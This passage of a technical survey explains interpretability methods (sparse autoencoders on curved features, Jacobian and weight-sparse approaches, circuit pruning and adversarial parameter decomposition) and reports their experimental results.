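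So superposition can explain some circles once we account for the correlations. This may be why GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but can't count forward from Monday. But Prieto and colleagues also describe a shape with a different origin. They trained a network to tell whether one city lies north-west of another, using data in which no two cities tended to occur together. The network learned the cities' map coordinates because it needed them for the comparison. Removing those coordinates cut its accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent, while keeping only the coordinates left it at 93 per cent. Interventions like these are therefore needed to tell whether a circle or a map is a by-product of compression or a variable in a computation.

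### What SAEs do with a curve

A few directions are enough to reconstruct a circle, but the sparsity penalty favours adding more, each pointing to a particular place on the circle, just as it favoured a single direction for a blue square. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same argument for multi-dimensional features in general.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether curved features could use up an SAE's dictionary. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when n directions are used for it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N directions grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With plausible values of 0.5 for α and 0.05 for β, a dictionary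 ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million directions found 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice is unknown. When the artificial features also varied in strength, as the weekday circles do, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider features that vary in strength more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count curve in much the same way, which suggests that larger ones did not divide it more finely.

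The design of the encoder also limits which shapes an SAE can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot pick out a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest. An SAE that keeps the k largest coefficients relies on concepts differing in angle, and it does badly when some concepts need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues propose an encoder based on distances to learned points, which isolated such concepts better in their tests on artificial data, a vision model and a small network trained on formal languages.

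Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how five SAE designs represent curves in Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a few features would span the subspace that contains a curve and serve as its coordinates. At the other extreme, each feature would cover its own stretch of the curve. The SAEs fell between the two, with overlapping features that covered parts of different sizes. On the curve for years, some features tracked the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others tracked the decade. Goodfire's summary of the same work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a temperature curve with a feature for cold weather at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

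An SAE can divide a curve into overlapping pieces in many ways, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features. Grouping the features afterwards could recover the curve, but grouping them by similar direction did not reliably identify features of the same curve, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles that way. Grouping features that switch on together, or that exclude each other, worked better.

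### Making the whole curve one node

A more direct remedy is to treat a subspace as a single node from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces an SAE for vision models that does this, called a block-sparse featurizer. It divides the coefficients into small blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active coefficients. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the activation vector as

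x = Σ z_g D_g + ε

where D_g is a set of perpendicular directions, z_g is a short list of numbers that gives the position within their subspace, and ε is the remainder. The sum runs over the active blocks. A whole circle of colours can then switch on as one unit, with no reward for cutting it into pieces.

Two groups of ten features can have 100 edges between them, but merging each group into a single node leaves only one. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so merging also makes circuits much easier to search for.

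But each edge now stands for a whole function. An edge from "character count" to "characters remaining" looks the same whether the head responds at 5 characters, at 17, or does something unrelated to counting. A linear edge between two six-dimensional nodes contains 36 numbers, which are left out of an edge count but would be included in a description length. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar problem with existing circuits. Testing them at a coarse level groups many different sets of edges into one apparently faithful circuit, which hides whether the circuit is unique.

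Merging can also hide the differences between circuits that make it difficult to choose nodes. If the fifty-dimensional animal subspace becomes one node, every circuit has one edge, but the graph no longer shows which circuits read "elephant" and which read "size".

A merged node is therefore useful only with a description of its contents. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a starting point by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year. The line-breaking study also describes what the heads do to those values. With the rule "shift the count by five and compare it with the width", one node for the count is smaller and more informative than ten features. Without such a rule, the merged node mostly hides the complexity.

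### One variable or several

These cases give good evidence that single dictionary directions are sometimes the wrong nodes, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that circuits in the same layer use incompatible variables. In Claude, several boundary heads read the same curve with different offsets, but each uses the position on the curve as a character count, so the same variable works for all of them.

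The weekday experiments also leave open whether any circuit reads a single day. In principle, one circuit could calculate with the angle while another recognised Monday. A dot product with Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for the days on either side, and a negative bias can remove the 0.62. Engels and colleagues showed that models use the angle, but they did not look for circuits that read single days from the same plane. SAE features for single days aren't evidence of such circuits, because SAE training favours these features whether or not any circuit uses them.

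Even if both kinds of circuit exist, a circle is too small for the conflict to add many edges. A Monday circuit has two edges if the nodes are the two coordinates, and a circuit that reads one coordinate has at most seven if the nodes are the days. The conflict becomes serious only when many features share a subspace of moderate size, as the thousand animals do. Colours, years and temperatures are richer than weekdays, but researchers have so far mapped their shapes and steered models along them without tracing the separate circuits that read them.

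## Training dictionaries and networks for few connections

If good variables have few connections between them, researchers can include the number of connections in the objective that selects the variables. Some researchers look for new coordinates or dictionaries in an existing network. OpenAI researchers instead trained new networks in which most weights are zero.

### A basis from activations and gradients

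*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024) was an early attempt. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so finding the variables only takes a change of coordinates. The method chooses these coordinates using the layer's activation vectors and the gradients of the next layer's features, which show how strongly those features respond to each direction.

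The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it finds the principal components of the activations, drops directions that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to have a variance of 1. It then stacks the gradients for all inputs into one matrix and computes the matrix's singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. The method drops those with almost no effect and uses the others as nodes.

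For the three-neuron layer that approximates x², the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons' activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input. The method therefore returns a single node, which holds exactly the quantity that the next layer uses. Without the gradients, principal components would rank a different direction first.

The method adds almost no reconstruction error because it discards only directions that barely vary or barely matter. It has no explicit penalty on edges and relies instead on the singular vectors to make the connections sparse. They do so for any single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that they do for a whole dataset and called their choice a guess.

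Bushnaq and colleagues tested the basis by ablating as many edges as possible without hurting the model. On a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components in every layer and in all five training runs. It also isolated one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When they set the activation along this direction to its average for each image's true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

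In a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five runs, but across the MLP layer in only three.

In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, but principal components did almost as well. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the other directions they examined had no clear meaning, and the edges across attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret. They suspected that language models have more features than dimensions after all.

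### Penalising derivatives between two dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders allow more features than dimensions. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two at once, one on the input x of an MLP layer and one on its output y. Each keeps only its k largest coefficients, usually 32. Let zⱼ be the coefficients of the input features and sᵢ those of the output features. To get from one to the other, rebuild x from the zⱼ, run the MLP, and encode the result. The loss is

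L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ|

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions. The last term is the new one. It is large when many input features strongly affect many output features. The dictionaries cannot lower it simply by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate, because training keeps every direction at length 1.

With 32,000 features on each side, a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion derivatives. But only 32 features on each side are active for each token, which leaves 1,024 derivatives per token, and Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes them with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the edge penalty adds little to the time needed to train two dictionaries.

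The penalty sharply reduced the number of derivatives above small thresholds such as 0.01. No derivative between active features became exactly zero, so the number of edges depends on the threshold. In Pythia-410M, a λ of about 0.5 made the connections much sparser while increasing the model's prediction loss only slightly. Much larger values damaged the reconstructions, almost entirely those of the output dictionary. Automated scores for how well a language model could describe the features hardly changed.

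A small derivative only shows that a small change to the input feature has little effect. Farnik and colleagues therefore tested a large change, subtracting 1 from input coefficients whose median was 2.5. The derivative predicted the size of the effect almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of feature pairs. In most of the exceptions, the change pushed the output feature past the threshold at which it switches off.

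Ordinary SAE scores had failed to distinguish trained networks from randomly initialised ones. The derivatives were sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty improved sparsity more in them than in the random ones. This suggests that the method finds structure the network learned.

Jacob Drori, an interpretability researcher, objected that training might just make the MLP's output smaller. Halving the output would halve every derivative, so more of them would fall below the threshold although no connection had disappeared. Farnik and colleagues had addressed a similar worry about their penalty. The penalty reduced measures dominated by the many small derivatives but left those dominated by the few large ones roughly unchanged, so it does more than shrink everything. But that check compares two kinds of dictionary on a trained network, so it doesn't settle Drori's objection to the comparison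 with random networks.

### Connections that stay off for every input

The Jacobian penalty applies to one token at a time, so an output feature may depend on a few features for one token and on a different few for the next. Its graph over all inputs can still be dense. Drori built a set of dictionaries that fixes the connections for all inputs, with a cross-layer transcoder for each MLP layer and an SAE for each attention layer. Leaving out some details of attention and normalisation, a later feature has the coefficient

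sᵢ = σ(Σⱼ mᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ zⱼ)

Here vᵢⱼ is the dot product of the earlier feature's writing direction and the later feature's reading direction, and σ sets all but the largest values to zero. The mask mᵢⱼ is 1 if the two features are connected and 0 if they aren't. The mask is learned along with the dictionaries.

During training, the dictionaries run in two modes. In one, they take the model's own activation vectors as input. In the other, each feature receives input only through its remaining connections. The loss includes the reconstruction error in both modes, the disagreement between them, and a penalty on the remaining connections. The result is nearly a standalone model with a sparse global graph, although it still uses the original network's attention patterns.

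Drori tested this on Pythia-70M and found that reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew. But even with every connection enabled, the error stayed well above that of ordinary dictionaries, because errors in each layer carry over to the next. Many features also never became active, as happened in the ordinary dictionaries. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but the graph was still complicated. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections.

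Drori was more worried about feature splitting that hid the direction the computation used. In Bushnaq's example, a later feature might depend only on whether the text mentions an animal. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each kind of animal, such as elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection to each, possibly hundreds in total. Penalising connections should discourage such splitting but did not prevent it in these experiments. Drori suggested using Matryoshka SAEs or grouping split features by hand, but acknowledged that Bushnaq's example might reflect a deeper problem.

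The second worry is about the mode that reads the original activations. Drori included it partly to keep the dictionaries close to the model's own mechanism, but it does not reliably do so. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built logic network to show that a cross-layer transcoder can read the true activations and still skip a step in the network's computation.

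### Why the animals still need more than one dictionary

The small version of the animal example has two attribute circuits and four animal circuits. The table shows two scores for each of the example's three dictionaries. The middle column is the sum of the absolute derivatives on one elephant input, as in the Jacobian penalty before scaling. The last column is the number of edges in all six circuits over all inputs, excluding edges that the ReLU cancels.

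| Nodes | Derivatives, one elephant input | Edges, all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Four animals | 2.4 | 12 |
| Two attributes | 3.4 | 10 |
| All six at half strength | 5.8 | 22 |

With the animals as nodes, for example, the elephant coefficient affects the elephant circuit with a derivative of 1, the size circuit with 0.8 and the furriness circuit with −0.6, so the absolute values sum to 2.4. The Jacobian penalty is lower with the animals as nodes because it counts only the features active on that input, while a global edge count is lower with the attributes. The local interaction basis doesn't distinguish between the two choices. If the six circuits make up the next layer, that layer responds equally strongly to every direction in the plane, so all rotations of the axes are equally good.

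No dictionary, including these, can have only six edges, one per circuit. For the size circuit to have only one edge, only one direction can have a size component, so all the others must lie along the furriness axis. For the furriness circuit to have only one edge as well, the dictionary must consist of one direction along each axis, but then the elephant circuit needs two edges. A stronger penalty can change which circuits get the extra edges, but every circuit still reads from the same weighted sum.

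Drori's masks suggest a way to avoid this problem. All six nodes could take their true values, with a mask that lets each circuit connect only to its own node. The mask would remove the unwanted contributions from the other nodes, so the elephant circuit would receive 1 and the size circuit 0.8. The graph would have six edges.

The reconstruction terms rule this out, because the six nodes still add up to twice the activation vector. If training halves the coefficients to correct the sum, each masked circuit receives only half its signal. Drori thought it might be possible to modify the method to deal with this, but did not try. The calculation suggests that the masks are less of an obstacle than the requirement that all the nodes add up to the activation vector.

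### Transformers with most weights set to zero

A network trained from scratch does not have to represent animals and attributes in the same few dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of non-zero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

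A network trained to have mostly zero weights needs no dictionary. The nodes of the graph are the network's own neurons, attention channels and residual stream coordinates, and the edges are its non-zero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights. Penalties like the Jacobian one only encourage sparse interactions. Because the graph describes the network itself, it has no reconstruction error, but the network predicts text less well than a dense one.

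To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each node, minimising the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The mask sets deleted nodes to their average value over the training data, and the same mask applies to all prompts and tokens.

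At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Part of the difference in size may come from measuring it by counting edges, because in a dense model nearly every weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, however little it contributes.

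### Three circuits checked by hand

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head ten layers later uses the detector to find the quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 edges to the whole network, so someone might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

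The circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy. One attention head measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A later head compares this depth with a threshold, and the result determines whether the network outputs one closing bracket or two. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the diagram have another 1,217.

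If this explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket, because the opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make the sparse model close a flat list twice.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

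### What sparse weights cost

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes both problems as unsolved.

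Some nodes remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Others carried information in their exact value, as the nesting-depth channel does, so knowing when they are active is not enough to explain them.

Individual weights are also only partly interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*) ablated single MLP weights and had a language model write a short rule for where each one matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They scored each rule with the same formula as loss recovered, ablating the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all tokens, restoring the weight on those tokens recovered at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it on all other tokens instead recovered at most 25 per cent.

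On new text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on the same children's stories with the same architecture. The rate was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. These rates are probably too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning or the state of a longer passage. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

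One of their examples bears directly on the choice of nodes. A neuron in the sparse code model responded to numbers in general, but rules for its nine input weights distinguished one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. "Detects numbers" is a fair label for the neuron, but it leaves out these distinctions, which are visible in the weights.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

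The pruning step is a weaker part of the method. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three English tasks, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, and some did on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not show what the full model was doing.

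Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit for a nonsense rule, in which the correct answer is "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. The method found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The method therefore separates the two tasks by circuit size, but a circuit for a rule that the model never learned should not exist.

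Pruning also changed what some nodes did. In the circuit for choosing a pronoun, one attention head attended to the name in the full model. After pruning, it attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not in the full model.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second method, which cannot explain the full model's behaviour. On new prompts with two names of the same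 gender, these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, while the full model gave it 81 per cent on average.

These failures do not carry over directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Ablating to averages usually gave larger circuits, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. The hand-checked bracket circuit also predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, which is better evidence for it than its small size. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

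In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained that such shortcuts can arise because a search over thousands of nodes can delete important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them. A false circuit that depends on one exact set of deletions should then fail.

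### From a sparse network back to a dense one

A circuit found in a sparse network describes only that network, even if the circuit is faithful. To connect sparse networks to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder that turns them back. During training, they also ran hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, and pushed the hybrids' predictions towards the dense model's.

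Gao and colleagues then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. Switching a quote-type channel from double to single sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. A channel for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that a sparse channel can correspond to a useful direction in the dense model, but they cover two channels chosen by hand, and the researchers call them preliminary.

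The animal example shows how the correspondence could fail. A sparse network 2,048 channels wide, the usual width in the study, has enough channels to give each of a thousand animals and fifty attributes its own. The size circuit could then read the size channel and the elephant circuit the elephant channel, with one edge each. This is the only method here that could give both kinds of variable their own nodes, but nobody has tested whether training would produce them.

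But the dense network would respond differently to an intervention. In the dense, two-dimensional version, adding "tiny" to an elephant lowers the elephant reading from 1 to 0.2. In the sparse network, the same change affects only the size channel, so the elephant channel stays at 1. The sparse graph therefore misdescribes how the dense network responds to this change, even though it is correct for its own network.

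A bridge would not remove the difference. Its decoder rebuilds the dense activation vector as a weighted sum over the sparse model's channels, so the same double counting occurs. Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. If the decoder rebuilds the vector from the elephant channel alone, changing the size channel has no effect on the dense model. If it splits the vector equally between the animal and attribute channels, each change has half the effect it should.

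Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, and they have some evidence for it. Both kinds of model do poorly on mostly the same tokens, and both make mistakes on long lists. But models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes for different reasons. A stronger test would change many channels, including some chosen at random, and check whether the sparse model's graph predicts what happens in the dense model.

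## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Dictionaries and bridges have to rebuild the activation vector as a sum over their nodes. Parameter decomposition drops this requirement and instead splits the network's weight matrices into simple parts that have to sum to the original matrices.

Most versions use parts of rank one. Such a part reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u, so it turns the activation vector a into (v·a)u. A matrix W made of these parts computes

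Wa = Σ (vᵢ·a) uᵢ

The reading directions vᵢ can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions of the space. In the animal example, one part can read "elephant" and write only to the elephant circuit, while another reads "size" and writes only to the size circuit. Each part reads from the whole activation vector, so the vector doesn't have to be divided among the parts.

### From toy networks to a language model

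*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) began this approach by introducing attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method splits a network's weights into parts, each of which is a full set of weights for the whole network. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network must need only a few of them to process any one input, and each part must be as simple as possible. The method assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition. This held approximately for the small networks in the paper, but whether it holds for larger ones is an empirical question.

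In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the original method impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. They switched to rank-one parts, which take far less memory, and trained a second network to predict which parts are needed for each input. To check the predictions, they removed random amounts of the other parts and compared the outputs before and after.

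Removing parts at random was too weak a check for language models, because an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made predictions worse than random guessing. In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging removals during training. It was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

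### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, Δ. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text. The importance network takes in the model's activation vectors and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position.
2. Choose a number r between 0 and 1 for each part, and multiply the part by m = g + (1 − g)r.
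3. Run the model with the altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions.
4. Adjust the parts and the importance network to reduce the loss.

A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the predictions should not depend on it. The remainder always has importance 0.

The loss has five terms:

- the KL divergence when the numbers r are random
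- the KL divergence when an adversary chooses r by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible
- the sum of gᵖ over all parts, averaged over token positions
- the sum of gᵖ log₂(1 + n), averaged in the same way, where n is the total of gᵖ for that part over the whole batch
- the squared size of the remainder

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third term closer to a simple count of the needed parts.

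The fourth term separates circuits that share a part. Two unrelated circuits that never run at the same position can sometimes fit into one rank-one part. Suppose the model needs this part at 512 positions in a batch, 256 for each circuit. With importances of 0 or 1, the third term totals 512 whether or not the part is split. The fourth term favours the split, because it totals 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609, for the single part and 2 × 256 × log₂ 257, or about 4,099, for two parts.

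### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking the output would be easier, but a useless decomposition could pass that test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate part for every text in the training data. Each part produces the right output for its text and does nothing else, and one more part makes them all sum to the network's original weights. Each text then needs only one part, but the parts amount to a lookup table and are unrelated to how the network works.

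The small animal example shows how VPD detects this. Suppose we split the size circuit into four parts, each reading one animal and writing that animal's size. With an elephant present and only the elephant part switched on, the circuit receives the correct value, 0.8. But the shrew part reads −1 and multiplies it by the shrew's size of −0.8, so switching it on adds another 0.8 and the circuit receives 1.6. This split fails because VPD tests it with the shrew part both on and off.

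The test also exposes parts whose effects cancel each other out, a possible cause of the false circuits in weight-sparse models. Removing only one of the parts changes the output, so VPD has to mark both as necessary.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one text needs the set of parts S₁ and another needs S₂, a model with every part in S₁ or S₂ should still give the right output on both texts. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations until they covered a whole topic and eventually the whole model. Merging ordinary per-input graphs isn't guaranteed to work, because a node missing from one graph may still interfere with the output on that graph's input when it is switched on.

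But requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because in a network with superposition each idle circuit adds a little noise. A hundred idle circuits that each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 in size, but an adversary who removed only the negative ones could raise the total to about 0.5. For their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so that it tends to find flaws that many inputs share. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring robustness to the removals that someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

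### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were alive, meaning the model needed them at least occasionally, and it needed an average of 205 at each token position.

The table shows how well the parts predict text without the remainder. "Compute recovered" is the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss.

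| Parts in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the learning rate was still high partway through the run. A model trained to completion on a quarter of the compute would have done better than this one had a quarter of the way through. Even so, the lower percentages are close to the 10 per cent for the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder, which replaced only one layer, though of a much larger model.

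An adversarial search can still break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the parts considerably more robust.

VPD also decomposes attention layers, which has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders. Most of the query and key parts it finds spread over several heads. In layer 1, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this query part greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing most of the others had little effect. A graph with attention heads as nodes would have split this behaviour across several nodes.

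### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with the VPD parts that were needed or with transcoders. At a given level of sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, or the total number of parameters in use.

But VPD was trained on the model's predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the predictions as well, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The result then depended on whether the transcoders received the original activation vectors or vectors that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy loss.

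| Replacement | Tested on original vectors | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original vectors | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. This suggests that they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD's stability across conditions is some evidence that its parts are closer to the original mechanism. But its training also exposes it to many partial replacements, so we would expect it to be stable anyway.

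VPD showed much less feature splitting than transcoders. As the number of available parts grew eightfold, the number that the model used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In a small single-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of features had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of parts when a small VPD decomposition was matched against a larger one.

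The 2.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the steady count, because VPD's parts seldom closely match those from another run. Between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best-matching reading directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and the writing directions 0.48. The figure for ordinary single-layer transcoders was 0.81, though it fell to 0.44 when they were trained on the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Even so, two runs of VPD could give a researcher quite different nodes for the same circuit.

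### The princess and her crown

To trace a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the parts fixed and look for the smallest set that preserves one prediction. They then give the edge from part j to part i the weight

(∂aᵢ/∂aⱼ) · aⱼ · gⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the parts' readings, gⱼ is the importance of part j, and the derivative measures only direct influence, not influence through other parts.

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The search kept 150 parts, and the two strongest edges to the output belong to different paths. One path starts at "princess". A part in the first MLP layer, active on female names and writing about women, passes information to the attention in the last layer, which carries it to the position of "lost". Removing this path's final attention part from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his".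 The other path starts at "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun after the verb.

The researchers also searched without an adversary, removing everything outside the set. Only six parts remained, nearly all of them from these two paths, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895. This circuit is excellent by the usual measure of faithfulness, but when an adversary could switch some of the removed parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. The graph with 150 parts still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same attack.

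This result led Bushnaq and colleagues to question the faithfulness of subnetworks that other researchers had found without adversarial ablation. It also means we can't compare the 150 parts directly with the roughly 200 neurons in the Llama circuits, because those circuits only had to pass tests with fixed baselines.

For "The prince lost his crown", the adversarial search kept 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Without an adversary, six parts were again enough. These six predicted "his" even on the princess prompt, so the model may use the male pronoun unless something indicates a woman. This evidence is weak because it comes from the kind of small graph that failed the adversarial test.

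### Editing the weights by hand

If a part does only one job, changing its writing direction should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that the model needs after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

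The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA to make the same change. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers had chosen this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

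*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same decomposition to choose which weights to fine-tune. Training just the one part whose label mentioned only German worked better than training a wider selection of parts.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports a stricter experiment, though not an independent test, because Sharkey also co-wrote the VPD paper. They studied a 12-layer model that completes the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". They swapped the writing directions within two pairs of parts, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer, and adjusted their strength. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training does not reward parts for working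 after such a swap, and the researchers tried no other pairs, so this is good evidence that these parts store the two associations.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

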